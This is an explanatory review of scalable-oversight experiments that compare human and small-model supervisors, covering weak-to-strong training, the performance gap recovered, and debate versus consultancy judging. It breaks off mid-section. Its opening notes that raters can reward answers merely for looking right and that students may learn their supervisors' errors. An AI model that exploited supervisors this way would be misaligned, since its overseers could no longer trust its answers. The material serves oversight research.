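# Designing experiments that compare human and model supervisors

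## What is a matched human-versus-model supervision experiment?

Companies that build language models train them partly on human judgement. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the company trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. This works while people can tell good answers from bad ones. It may fail when a model writes a program too long for anyone to read or answers a question in a field its raters don't know, because the raters may then reward an answer for looking right. Researchers on *scalable oversight* look for ways for a weaker supervisor to direct a stronger system.

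A *supervisor* is a person or model whose answers or labels researchers use to judge or train another model. The stronger model that learns from those labels is the *student*. In many experiments, researchers use a small language model in place of a person as the weaker supervisor. A *matched experiment* tests the *proxy claim*, that results with small-model supervisors predict results with human supervisors. People and a small model supervise the same tasks by the same methods, so that the type of supervisor is the intended difference, and researchers compare the results.

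### Why a small model takes the person's place

One reason to use a small model as the supervisor is that the real problem could not yet be studied. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), which announced the company's research programme on the subject, said that researchers could not yet directly examine the supervision of systems much smarter than people. On most test questions of the time, a competent person with enough hours could check the model's answer, so a human supervisor would not have been weak relative to the model. Having a small model supervise a much larger one recreates the gap in ability.

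That reason is now somewhat weaker. *Trust Functions* (2026) starts from the premise that reliable human supervision breaks down as models approach and sometimes pass human performance on complex tasks. If so, it has become easier to find tasks on which ordinary people are weaker than the model they supervise, and these tasks can be used in matched experiments.

Researchers also use models as judges to save money and time. For a study of human judges, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people and collected data from February to August. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models as judges, explicitly to cut cost and speed up iteration, and covered nine tasks with about five million model calls. Researchers outside safety face the same trade-off when they replace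 expert ratings with model ratings. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, observes that they typically justify the replacement by reporting how often the two kinds of rater agree. Agreement is weak evidence for the proxy claim. If a person and a model agree on 80 of 100 questions, the other 20 could be the ones on which a supervision method helps the person and misleads the model.

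### The OpenAI set-up and the performance gap recovered

The standard design for training studies comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI. They used questions whose correct answers they already had, and proceeded as follows.

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model (that is, trained it further on one particular task) with correct labels. This model is the supervisor.
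2. They had the supervisor label new questions, ones outside its own training data. Some of these labels are wrong.
3. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. This model is the student.
4. They fine-tuned the same large model separately on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.
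5. They scored all three against the *answer key*, the answers treated as correct.

Step 1 uses correct labels, which are unavailable in the real problem. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh treats a weak model as a valid proxy for a person on the condition that only the weak model, and not the models it supervises, may learn from correct labels. The ceiling model is an exception because it serves only as a benchmark.

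*Weak-to-strong generalization* is the name for what happens when the student ends up more accurate than its supervisor. The usual measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR. Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of test questions, the student on 78%, and the ceiling is 90%. Then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor) = (78 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 18 / 30 = 0.6

The student has closed six tenths of the gap between its supervisor's performance and its own best performance. A student at 60% would score 0, and one at 90% would score 1. A student that does worse than the model that taught it gets a negative score, so one at 57% would score −0.1.

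A student that learned to reproduce its supervisor's labels perfectly, errors included, would have exactly the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of 0. Researchers hope the student will do better because a large pretrained model already has most of the relevant knowledge and needs the labels only to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues found that the results varied widely by task. On standard language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap under a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. In reward modelling, where the task is to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10%. Adding a training term that let the student keep its own confident predictions raised the benchmark figure to nearly 80% for the student and supervisor that were furthest apart.

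Researchers still use the design. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which describes AI agents that search for better training methods, the weak model again "stands in for humans". Two researchers spent a week tuning known methods on a pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.23; the agents reached 0.97. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the project's technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an attempt to apply one of the agents' best methods to a production-scale model, where the gain was within the noise. They suspect that their implementation was at fault, and they made only one attempt. Still, a method that works with one pair of models may not work with another, and replacing a model supervisor with a person is a bigger change than switching to a new pair of models.

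### Two differences the OpenAI authors named

Burns and colleagues listed two respects in which their set-up may be easier than the real problem.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* calls one difference between its experiments and human supervision *imitation saliency*. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human text. Such a student, trained on human labels, could learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the correct one, and would then repeat its supervisors' mistakes. Current students have had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's mistakes, and the larger students in the OpenAI experiments agreed less with their supervisor's errors than the smaller ones did. Imitation could therefore be a rarer failure in the laboratory than it will be later, and measured PGR could be too high. The paper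 adds that people may make different kinds of errors from small models, and its early trials with artificial label errors suggested that the kind of error affects what a student learns.

They call the other difference *pretraining leakage*. Today's models train on text that includes examples of people doing most of the tested tasks well. GPT-4 had very likely seen science questions much like those in the benchmarks, so its ability to answer them was easy to bring out. The training text would have no such examples of knowledge beyond the human level. A model might acquire that knowledge indirectly and hold it in a form that is harder to bring out with labels. This difference too would make present results optimistic.

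A matched experiment can directly test the worry about imitation, but not the one about leakage. To test imitation, the experimenter trains one copy of a student on human labels and another on a small model's labels, then counts how often each copy repeats its supervisor's errors. The result still depends on how well today's students predict people. The experiment can't test leakage because both copies have the same pretraining, and changing the supervisor doesn't change that. Burns and colleagues proposed a check with people, in which "3rd grade humans" would supervise the strongest models, to see whether the results would be qualitatively similar.

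### Scoring judgements and training students

The OpenAI experiments end by measuring the accuracy of a trained student. In many other studies, a supervisor answers questions with some form of help, and the researchers score those answers against the key without training a student. A supervisor in this role is called a *judge*, and the two forms of help that researchers have compared most are debate and consultancy.

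In a *debate*, two models (or two people) argue for opposing answers and the judge chooses between them. Michael and colleagues used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. The judge began by stating how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, after which the judge and the debaters took turns. Debaters could quote short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine. After each round the judge gave new probabilities and either stopped or took a small point penalty to continue.

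In a *consultancy*, one expert, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, and the judge decides whether to accept that answer. The assigned answer is correct half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline representing a worst case of RLHF, in which the consultant deliberately argues for a wrong answer in half the sessions. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that judges would see as much argument per round as in a debate.

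Kenton and colleagues ran both procedures with model judges and added a third condition, direct question answering, in which the judge gets no help from a stronger model. That condition measures the judge's *unaided accuracy*, which is needed to tell whether debate helped or only did less harm than consultancy. Their debates differed from the earlier ones in that the number of rounds was fixed, normally at three, the judge read the finished transcript without asking questions, and all the debaters were models. If the human judges in one paper are more accurate than the model judges in the other, the cause could be any of these differences or the choice of questions. Published figures from separate human and model studies therefore cannot settle the proxy claim. Testing it requires a matched experiment, designed to keep these conditions the same for human and model judges.

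Results from one kind of study do not carry over to the other without further evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites the OpenAI result as showing that having weak models judge debates between stronger ones is viable in principle. But the OpenAI supervisors read no debates, and the encouraging result was that students did better than the labels they were trained on. A judge's accuracy does not determine what a student would learn from it. Two judges can both be right 80% of the time, one with errors scattered at random and the other wrong on every question of a certain type, and a student would pick up the second pattern far more easily. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments give no direct evidence about debate as a training method. Ansh describes the two lines of work as separate remedies for one problem, one that improves the supervisor's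 signal and one that gets the student to generalize well from a poor signal, and recommends combining them.

### A hypothetical study

The example from here on is an imaginary study with 500 two-choice questions that have checked answers. Recruited non-experts and one small model answer the questions, once from the question alone and once after reading a short debate. A stronger model writes the debates in advance, and the people and the small model read the same ones. The study yields four accuracy figures, two for the people and two for the small model. This design only scores judgements, but it becomes a training study if the researchers then use each of the four sets of answers as labels to train a fresh copy of the same student model.

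### Three strengths of the proxy claim

The proxy claim that "small models predict people" can mean at least three things. The strongest version is that human and model supervisors reach *the same accuracy* under each method. A weaker version is that they show *the same method effect*, where a method effect is the difference in accuracy between two supervision methods for one type of supervisor. The weakest version is only that the methods have *the same ranking* by accuracy for both types of supervisor.

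| Supervisor | Question alone | After the debate | Method effect | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 62% | 78% | +16 points | Debate |
| Small model | 55% | 60% | +5 points | Debate |

The accuracies of people and the small model differ by 7 points without the debate and by 18 with it. The effect of debate is more than three times as large for people as for the model. The two methods still rank in the same order for both, so a paper could truthfully report that the small model had "predicted" the human result.

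Equal accuracies imply equal method effects, and equal effects imply the same ranking, but the reverse doesn't hold in either case. If the small model had gone from 50% to 66%, its method effect would have matched the human one exactly, even though its accuracy would have been much lower. With only two methods, a matching ranking is weak evidence because it would occur by chance half the time. Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways, so a matching ranking would be much stronger evidence.

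How strong a claim a researcher needs depends on how it will be used. The ranking is enough to choose which of several methods to develop further. To decide whether debates are worth their cost, the researcher needs the size of the effect, and to promise that human reviewers will catch a stated share of a system's wrong answers, the researcher needs the accuracy itself. The same distinctions apply to training studies, which measure the student's accuracy instead of the judge's and compare two ways of training on the labels instead of two ways of judging.

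Most of the available evidence concerns the ranking. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which both human and model judges did worse under consultancy than under debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), every type of judge did better with debate than with consultancy, although accuracy differed between types. But even the ranking can depend on which small model the researcher picks. Kenton and colleagues found that on questions where judge and debaters had the same information, GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate than without one, while Gemma 7B, the weakest judge they tried, did better without one.

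## What happened when people and models judged the same debates?

In three studies, researchers had people and language models judge debates and scored both against an answer key. People beat the models in the 2024 study. In the 2025 study, people and a model without special instructions scored almost the same. In the October 2026 study, most of the models were far more accurate than the people but gained less from the debates, and several did worse after reading them. Much of this variation comes from the tasks, because a model may have already learned the answer to a question about published science but not to one about a story it has never been shown.

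### Questions about a story the judge could not read

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built on the hidden-story task of Michael and colleagues, using models as the debaters. Each question paired the correct answer with the wrong one that earlier readers had found most tempting. Debates ran for three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. Consultants again had twice that word limit, and software again checked the quotations.

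GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, played the debaters and consultants. It wrote 16 versions of every argument. Another copy of the model, which couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive version.

The researchers recruited and trained 30 people, then kept 21 for how well they agreed with one another and explained their answers. These 21 made 953 judgements on 47 questions over four weeks. In the *static* version of each method, the person read a finished transcript and chose an answer. In the *interactive* version, the person could also comment or ask questions after each round. Consultancy needs someone to question the consultant, so in its static version GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and the person only made the final choice.

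| Judge | Unaided | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People were more accurate than model judges in every condition, so the strongest version of the proxy claim fails here, but the methods ranked in the same order for both. Debate improved on unaided accuracy by 28 points for both people and models, while its advantage over consultancy was 10 points for people and 22 for models. A researcher with only the model results would have expected debate's advantage over consultancy to be more than twice what it was for people.

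The matching 28-point gains may also be a coincidence. Khan and colleagues could not ask people the same question twice, as they could with a model, so the figure for unaided people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, which may have been easier or harder.

They also adapted the PGR to judges, using the accuracy of a judge who can read the story as the ceiling. For models the ceiling was 92.5%, so debate closed 28 of 44.5 points, or 0.63 of the gap. For people the paper gives only a figure of 89% from earlier readers of the same kind of question, which it describes as a lower bound. Debate closed 0.97 of the gap for people if their ceiling is 89%, and 0.7 if it is 100%. On this measure people probably gained more from debate than models did, although the raw gain was the same.

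Two smaller results go against the proxy claim. People were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, but model judges, tested on a larger set of 400 questions, did worse when a model had questioned the debaters during the debate. A researcher who relied on the model judges would have dropped interaction as harmful.

Khan and colleagues also conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them. They used model judges to rate debaters on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. One version of Claude 2.1 scored 79 and one of GPT-3.5 scored −60, compared with 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo debater. When people judged debates by the two lower-rated models, their accuracy was very similar for both, despite the 139-point difference in rating.

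GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments in the debates and also served as a judge. Model judges were more accurate when the same model had selected the arguments, so this arrangement favoured GPT-4-Turbo, but people still did better. Other features of the experiment favoured the people, who had been trained and screened. The paper describes the model judges as equal in ability to the debaters, except that they didn't have the story. Less capable judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were less accurate, so a small model would probably have been further from the human results.

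This study's results depend on hiding the text from the judge. In preliminary tests on general-knowledge questions, where the judge had at least as much information as the debaters, Claude 2 did no better after reading debates between copies of GPT-4 than without them.

### COVID-19 claims and judges with opinions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who already had views on the subject, as people who supervise AI systems often do. The researchers screened 650 people on the recruitment site Prolific and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. These 68 people judged 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o had access to the relevant sources and argued both sides of each debate, or the assigned side of each consultancy. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, questioned the model or models over three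 rounds, and then answered again.

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions. Consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, over another 448 sessions. The harm came mostly from consultants contradicting judges who were right. In the 140 sessions where this happened, only 49% of the judges kept the correct answer.

Consultancy had an effect of −7.5 points for judges with mainstream beliefs and +5.0 for sceptics, while debate added about 7 points for both. As a result, debate finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy in the mainstream group but only 4.7 ahead among sceptics, a difference small enough to be chance. These data therefore contain no single effect of method on people for a model to match, and a model whose results agreed with one group's would have been far from the other's.

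The researchers gave some model judges *personas*, instructions to judge as a person with a given background and given beliefs about COVID-19. After debate, models with personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for models without them and 70.1% for people. The paper takes the 78.5% as a sign that such models might supervise advanced systems. Accuracy is a reasonable criterion for a judge, but a model standing in for people should be about as accurate as they are. The model without a persona was therefore the better substitute. Its score was within half a point of the human score, while the model with a persona scored about 8 points higher than people.

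The near-tie between people and the plain model is weaker evidence than it looks. Journal articles and news coverage had discussed many of these claims at length, so a model could have reached 70% partly from memory, while people reached it through the debate. The interactive format also complicates the comparison, because a person's questions shape the transcript. A model that holds its own session reads a different debate, and a model that reads the person's transcript benefits from questions it did not think of. The researchers also tried model judges on claims about climate change, but no people judged those claims, so the results show only whether the model findings carry over to a second topic.

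### People and models on little-known science

The newest and largest study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models. The NeurIPS conference accepted the paper for 2026.

The questions covered ten developments in science and technology that few laypeople follow closely, with ten pairs of statements on each. On supersonic aircraft, for instance, a participant first chose between two general beliefs, either that people have built aircraft capable of flying at or above the speed of sound or that they have not managed to do so reliably. The participant then chose between two specific statements, one saying that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the other that it paid for exploratory research and gave up when the idea proved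 unworkable. After reading a debate about the specific pair, the participant chose again.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of every debate, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debates had no hidden passage and no tool for checking quotations. Each person judged only one debate, and their first choice was used to measure unaided accuracy. The researchers kept roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs.

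Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple tests. Nineteen people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The comparison between the two methods is less certain than those figures suggest. The consultancy group started ten points higher, partly because a larger share of its members held true general beliefs (48 of 80, against 47 of 92). The final scores differ by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6, so the data are quite compatible with no true difference. Giving people with true and false beliefs equal weight in both conditions widens the gap to 11 points, which is still only about one and a half standard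 errors.

The debate group's low starting score is also a problem. Someone who guesses wrong and then guesses again has an even chance of being right, so a group that starts below 50% by bad luck will tend to improve whatever it reads. Two other conditions help show how much this matters, because participants in them also read a debate alone and answered again before discussing their answers with other people or with models. The published percentages imply that one condition had 127 people, whose score rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, and the other had 105, whose score rose from 50.5% to 54.3%.

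Adding these to the original 92 gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 25 did the reverse. A split this uneven would rarely happen by chance, so people probably did learn from the debates. But the best estimate of the gain is about 10 points, well below the headline result of 16.

### Why the model results are hard to compare

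Carro and colleagues had eight models each judge nearly all the debates, with the arguments in both orders. The table shows results without special instructions and with a standing instruction that gave the model a general belief, which was true in half the runs and false in the other half.

| Judge | No instructions: before → after debate | Belief in instructions: before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
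| People (92) | 41.3% → 57.6% | not applicable |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 53.1% → 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 63.1% → 43.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 44.2% → 39.8% |

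Without instructions, GPT-5.2 improved and Gemma-3-4B got much worse, but no other change was statistically clear. Claude Sonnet 4's decline just missed the usual threshold for significance. The claim in the paper's title that weaker models do not correct their judgements is therefore too sweeping for the paper's own data.

The larger difficulty is that these models started near 80% accuracy on average, while people started below 50%. A judge that starts out right 85% of the time can gain at most 15 percentage points, but it can lose far more by abandoning right answers. Of the 54 people in the main condition who began with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) corrected it. GPT-5.2 began with fewer wrong answers, but it was at least as likely as people to correct them, fixing 13 of 30 (43%).

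Claude Sonnet 4's results show that a judge's initial accuracy alone can determine whether debate raises or lowers its score. Before the debates, Claude had 162 answers right and 28 wrong. People in the main condition lost about 11% of their right answers and corrected 35% of their wrong ones. At those rates, a judge with Claude's initial answers would lose 17 right answers and correct 10 wrong ones, lowering its accuracy by about 4 points. Claude also lost 17 but corrected 5, so by this measure the reported difference between people benefiting from debate and Claude not benefiting comes to five answers.

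That calculation isn't a fair comparison either. Many of the people's right answers were lucky guesses, which should be easy to give up, while more of the model's rested on knowledge. The mistakes of a model that knows most of the material may also be unusually hard to correct. But the calculation does show that people can improve and a model can get worse even if both respond to arguments in the same way. Carro and colleagues name the models' lack of room to improve as a plausible explanation.

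The paper reports no statistical test comparing the change in people with the change in models. A significant gain in one group but not the other does not establish that the gains differ. A rough calculation from the published percentages, treating all judgements as independent, gives mixed results. The 92 people gained 10.8 points more than GPT-5.2, with a standard error of about 5.3. With all 324 people who read a debate, the difference shrinks to 4.6 points with a standard error of 3.4, which is no evidence of a real difference. The difference from Claude Sonnet 4 is 16.5 points with a standard error of 3.7, which is too large to attribute to chance, although the starting points still confound the comparison.

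Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with between four and eight billion parameters, are the closest to the small supervisors in the training experiments. All three lost accuracy, but much of the loss came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the debater with the correct statement went first and 27.3% when that debater went second. It chose the statement argued first about 70% of the time either way. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 42.4% when the correct debater went second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when tested with beliefs in its instructions.

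Gemma mostly followed the order of the arguments, so its collapse is little evidence about whether a small model can weigh them. The proxy claim still failed in practice, because a researcher who used Gemma to decide whether debate was worth trying with people would have concluded that debate does harm.

### Giving a model a person's beliefs

Models were instructed to hold a belief in an attempt to remove the difference in starting points. Half the runs began with a true general belief and half with a false one, and average accuracy before the debate fell to around 50% for most models. After the debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained 9.9 points and GPT-4o had gained 7.1, both statistically clear. Gemini's gain was almost the same as the 10-point gain for all 324 people. So two of the eight models did correct their judgements under the condition meant to make the comparison fair. Average accuracy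 barely changed for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, and it fell 19 points for Qwen.

However, people and models with similar average accuracy still judged differently. In the main condition, people with false general beliefs answered 20% of the specific questions correctly, while those with true ones answered 62% correctly. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 13% and 91%. Models' specific answers followed their general beliefs more closely, agreeing with them 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

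The two kinds of judge also revised their answers differently. After the debate, accuracy among people with false beliefs rose from 20% to 44%. Among models with false beliefs, accuracy fell from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2, but rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Consultancy moved Claude's accuracy towards 50%, from 92% to 75% with a true belief and from 11% to 21% with a false one.

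These changes are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to respond authentically from its assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the false answer may not have been persuaded by the arguments, or it may be staying in its assigned role. Carro and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and say that some of the results may come from how models balance instructions.

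The researchers also tried other ways to instil beliefs in the three small models. One was to add demographic details to the instructions. Another, *persona capping*, changes the model's internal activity. The researchers recorded that activity while the model answered questions as a given character, such as an astronomer or someone with a lifelong fear of flying, and compared it with the model's ordinary activity to find the direction in which the two differ. During the experiment, they raised the activity along that direction whenever it fell below a set threshold.

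Capping alone produced the intended belief in only 58% of specific answers. Combining it with the belief instruction and the demographic details raised this to 79%. But capping also damaged Gemma's knowledge. Even when the character was meant to have true beliefs, the model's accuracy before the debate was 59% to 66%, compared with 72% without any intervention. None of the methods made debate useful to the small models, which lost 8 to 11 points on average with each method.

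These experiments and the COVID-19 study, where personas raised accuracy by almost 9 points, show that an experimenter can make a model judge score about the same as people, higher than them or far lower by changing its instructions. A matching score after such adjustment is poor evidence for the proxy claim unless the model also changes its mind on the same questions as people do.

### Whether errors cancel out

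Pooling several judgements of the same debate gives a clue to whether judges make the same mistakes, because mistakes tend to cancel out only when they differ. Khan and colleagues combined the answers of up to six people, weighted by confidence, and raised human accuracy after debate from 88% to as much as 98%. A majority vote over repeated judgements by GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by only 4 points.

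Carro and colleagues found a similar contrast, with accuracy rising more for people than for a model. They sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three, making 72 groups. The majority vote was correct in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. For three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with a mixture of true and false beliefs, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8%.

In both studies, the human judges were different individuals and the model judges were copies of one model, so the contrast is partly built into the design. But a real substitution would involve the same contrast, because a laboratory that replaces a pool of human raters with a small model usually replaces many judges with one.

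People and models also differed in their confidence. People in the hidden-story study were underconfident after debates, while GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. In the science study, discarding human answers given with less than 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 75%, but left little more than a quarter of the answers. Models with a false belief in their instructions were less confident when they were right than when they were wrong, so the same filter could make their labels worse.

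### Which version of the proxy claim each study tests

| Study | Questions | People | Models | Main mismatch | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 47 on hidden stories | 21 trained judges: unaided 60%, consultancy 78%, debate 88% | Unaided 48%, consultancy 54%, debate 76% | Unaided human score from other questions; GPT-4-Turbo both selected arguments and judged | Accuracy, method effect, ranking |
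| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 121 COVID-19 claims; climate claims for models only | 68 judges chosen by belief: debate 63.2% → 70.1%, consultancy 61.4% → 60.0% | After debate: 69.8% without persona, 78.5% with | Personas; models' prior knowledge | Accuracy, ranking |
| Carro and colleagues | 100 pairs of statements on science | Debate 41.3% → 57.6% (92 people), consultancy 51.3% → 48.8% (80 people) | Claude Sonnet 4: debate 85.3% → 79.0%, consultancy 84.4% → 76.6% | Starting accuracy; human groups began ten points apart | Accuracy, method effect, ranking |

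People and models were equally accurate in only one case, when the plain model judged COVID-19 claims using a single method. A method had the same effect on people and models in some comparisons but not in others, even within the same study. This depended on the baseline in the hidden-story experiment and on the choice of model in the science experiment.

In all three studies, both people and models did better with debate than with consultancy. In the science study, people scored 8.9 points higher after debate and Claude Sonnet 4, the only model to try both methods, scored 2.4 points higher, but neither difference is statistically reliable. Debate also beat no help for both people and models when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On science questions without a hidden text, people and GPT-5.2 improved on their first answers after debate, but Gemma-3-4B did worse with debate than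 without it.

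## What happened when one student was trained on human labels and on model labels?

The debate experiments scored judges' answers but did not train a student on them. In two papers, researchers trained copies of one student on either human labels or a small model's labels for which of two chatbot replies is better. In both, students trained on the small model's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels. This is weak evidence for the proxy claim, because the small model had learned to label from people's choices in the same dataset and other models scored the students.

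### Two sets of labels for the same replies

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers chose the more helpful and harmless of two replies to a prompt. After filtering by length, they had about 100,000 pairs for training and 11,000 for testing.

1. They divided the training pairs into two parts, kept the human labels on the first and set aside those on the second.
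2. They trained OPT-125M, a 2022 model with 125 million parameters, on the first part. It learned to imitate the preferred replies and then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more probable relative to the other.
3. They had this small model label the second part. It marked as better whichever reply had gained more in probability, proportionally, during DPO.
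4. They trained students with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on the second part with the small model's labels, and separate copies on the same pairs with the original human labels. The training algorithm was the same.
5. They had both copies answer the test prompts and scored the answers with a "gold" reward model, a larger model trained to predict which replies people prefer.

The table gives average gold rewards for two students and includes results with two other small labellers. The scale has no natural unit. For comparison, the 1.3-billion-parameter student scored about 2.2 before any training.

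| Source of labels | Student with 1.3 billion parameters (OPT) | Student with 7 billion parameters (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.63 | 7.19 |
| OPT-125M | 4.84 | 7.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 4.87 | 8.01 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 4.55 | 7.27 |

Tao and Li conclude that the small model's labels match or exceed human ones. For the smaller student, the results support only "match". Over five random splits of the data, it averaged 4.81 with the small model's labels and 4.67 with human labels. Given the published variances (0.12 and 0.14), the standard error of the difference is about 0.23, so the difference of 0.14 could easily be chance. For each of five students, GPT-4 also compared answers from the copy trained on human labels and the copy trained on the small model's labels, and it preferred each about half the time. It saw only 100 prompts, too few to reliably detect a true win rate of 45% or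 55%.

The result held for summaries of Reddit posts as well as for chatbot replies. It also held approximately when the small model learned from a sixteenth of the HH-RLHF data (about 6,000 human labels).

Tao and Li present this as a challenge to Burns and colleagues, who had found poor weak-to-strong generalization in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues measured how often a student's choices agreed with human preferences, which treats the human labels as correct. Tao and Li consider those labels too noisy for that purpose and instead measured the quality of the replies a student writes. Both findings could be right, since a student can disagree with people about many pairs of replies that are close in quality and still write good replies.

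### Where the match breaks down

The experiment uses the same reply pairs, student and algorithm with both supervisors, which meets most of the requirements of a matched experiment. But the supervisors are not independent, because the small model learned its task from the crowd workers.

If each worker picks the better reply 70% of the time and errs at random otherwise, a model trained on thousands of these choices can't learn the errors, because nothing in the replies predicts them. It can learn what the correct choices have in common, so it may label new pairs more accurately than the workers did. If model labels produced the better student for this reason, the experiment would show that pooling many people's judgements beats asking one person, and a laboratory could get a similar benefit by collecting several human labels per pair. It would not show how a student performs under a supervisor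 that makes its own mistakes.

The two copies of the student also differed before DPO began, because each had first learned to imitate the replies that its own labels marked as better. Tao and Li also ran DPO without this first stage, so that both copies started from the same model. The gold rewards were then 3.83 with the small model's labels and 3.77 with human labels, an even smaller difference. The unequal start therefore probably doesn't explain the tie.

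The human and model labels agreed on only 60.6% of pairs. Where they disagreed, the gold reward model matched the small model's label in 44.3% of pairs and the human label in the rest. By the experiment's own standard, the human labels were therefore correct on about 4.5 percentage points more of the data, but the student trained on them did no better.

In a control experiment that helps explain this, Tao and Li reversed human labels at random until 60.6% matched the originals, the same agreement rate as the model labels. They then trained the 1.3-billion-parameter student on these altered labels. They also trained it separately on the pairs where the model labels agreed with the human labels and on the pairs where they didn't.

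| Pairs used for training | Agreement with people | Gold reward, small model's labels | Gold reward, random reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6% | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only those that agree | 100% | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only those that disagree | 0% | 4.01 | 1.53 |

Random reversals did much more damage than the small model's disagreements, even though there were equal numbers of each. The small model mostly disagreed with people when the two replies were similar in quality, so choosing the other reply did little harm. On pairs where they disagreed, the reply people chose scored only 0.36 higher on average, compared with a gap of 2.27 between the better and worse reply on pairs where they agreed.

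### When another model does the scoring

Preference data have no independently established correct answers. In one of Tao and Li's examples, a user asks which vegetables offer the most health benefits. The crowd worker preferred a reply that asked what the user meant, while the small model preferred one that guessed kale, broccoli, cauliflower and cabbage. The gold reward model scored the guess 6.82 and the question 3.25, so the small model's choice counted as correct, although whether it is better to guess or to ask is a matter of opinion.

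This matters because the scorer may share the small model's biases. Both are language models trained on preferences, and both might rate long or confident replies higher than people do. A student trained on the small model's labels would then learn to write such replies and get higher scores for them. Tao and Li repeated the evaluation with two other reward models and got the same ordering, so a quirk of one scorer is an unlikely explanation, but all three could have the same bias. Such a bias could also undermine their argument that human labels are unreliable because the small model "beat" them on 44.3% of disputed pairs, since this assumes that the reward model scored those pairs correctly.

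GPT-4 isn't much help on the pairs that matter most, those where people and the small model disagreed. Tao and Li asked it ten times per pair which reply was better and recorded how often it gave its more common answer. That share averaged 66% on the disputed pairs, compared with 84% on the pairs where people and the small model agreed. In ten tosses of a fair coin, the more common side comes up about 62% of the time on average, so GPT-4 had little or no stable preference on most disputed pairs.

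The students also scored about the same under labellers with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the smallest labeller sometimes did better than GPT-4. Tao and Li infer that a labeller's size matters little. But the better labellers may have been more accurate in ways that the reward model couldn't detect. Only an answer key that doesn't come from a model of the same kind could distinguish these explanations.

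### Giving confident labels more weight

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, extended this work by letting the small model's confident labels count for more. Their labeller gives each reply a score, and the weight of a pair depends on the gap between the two scores:

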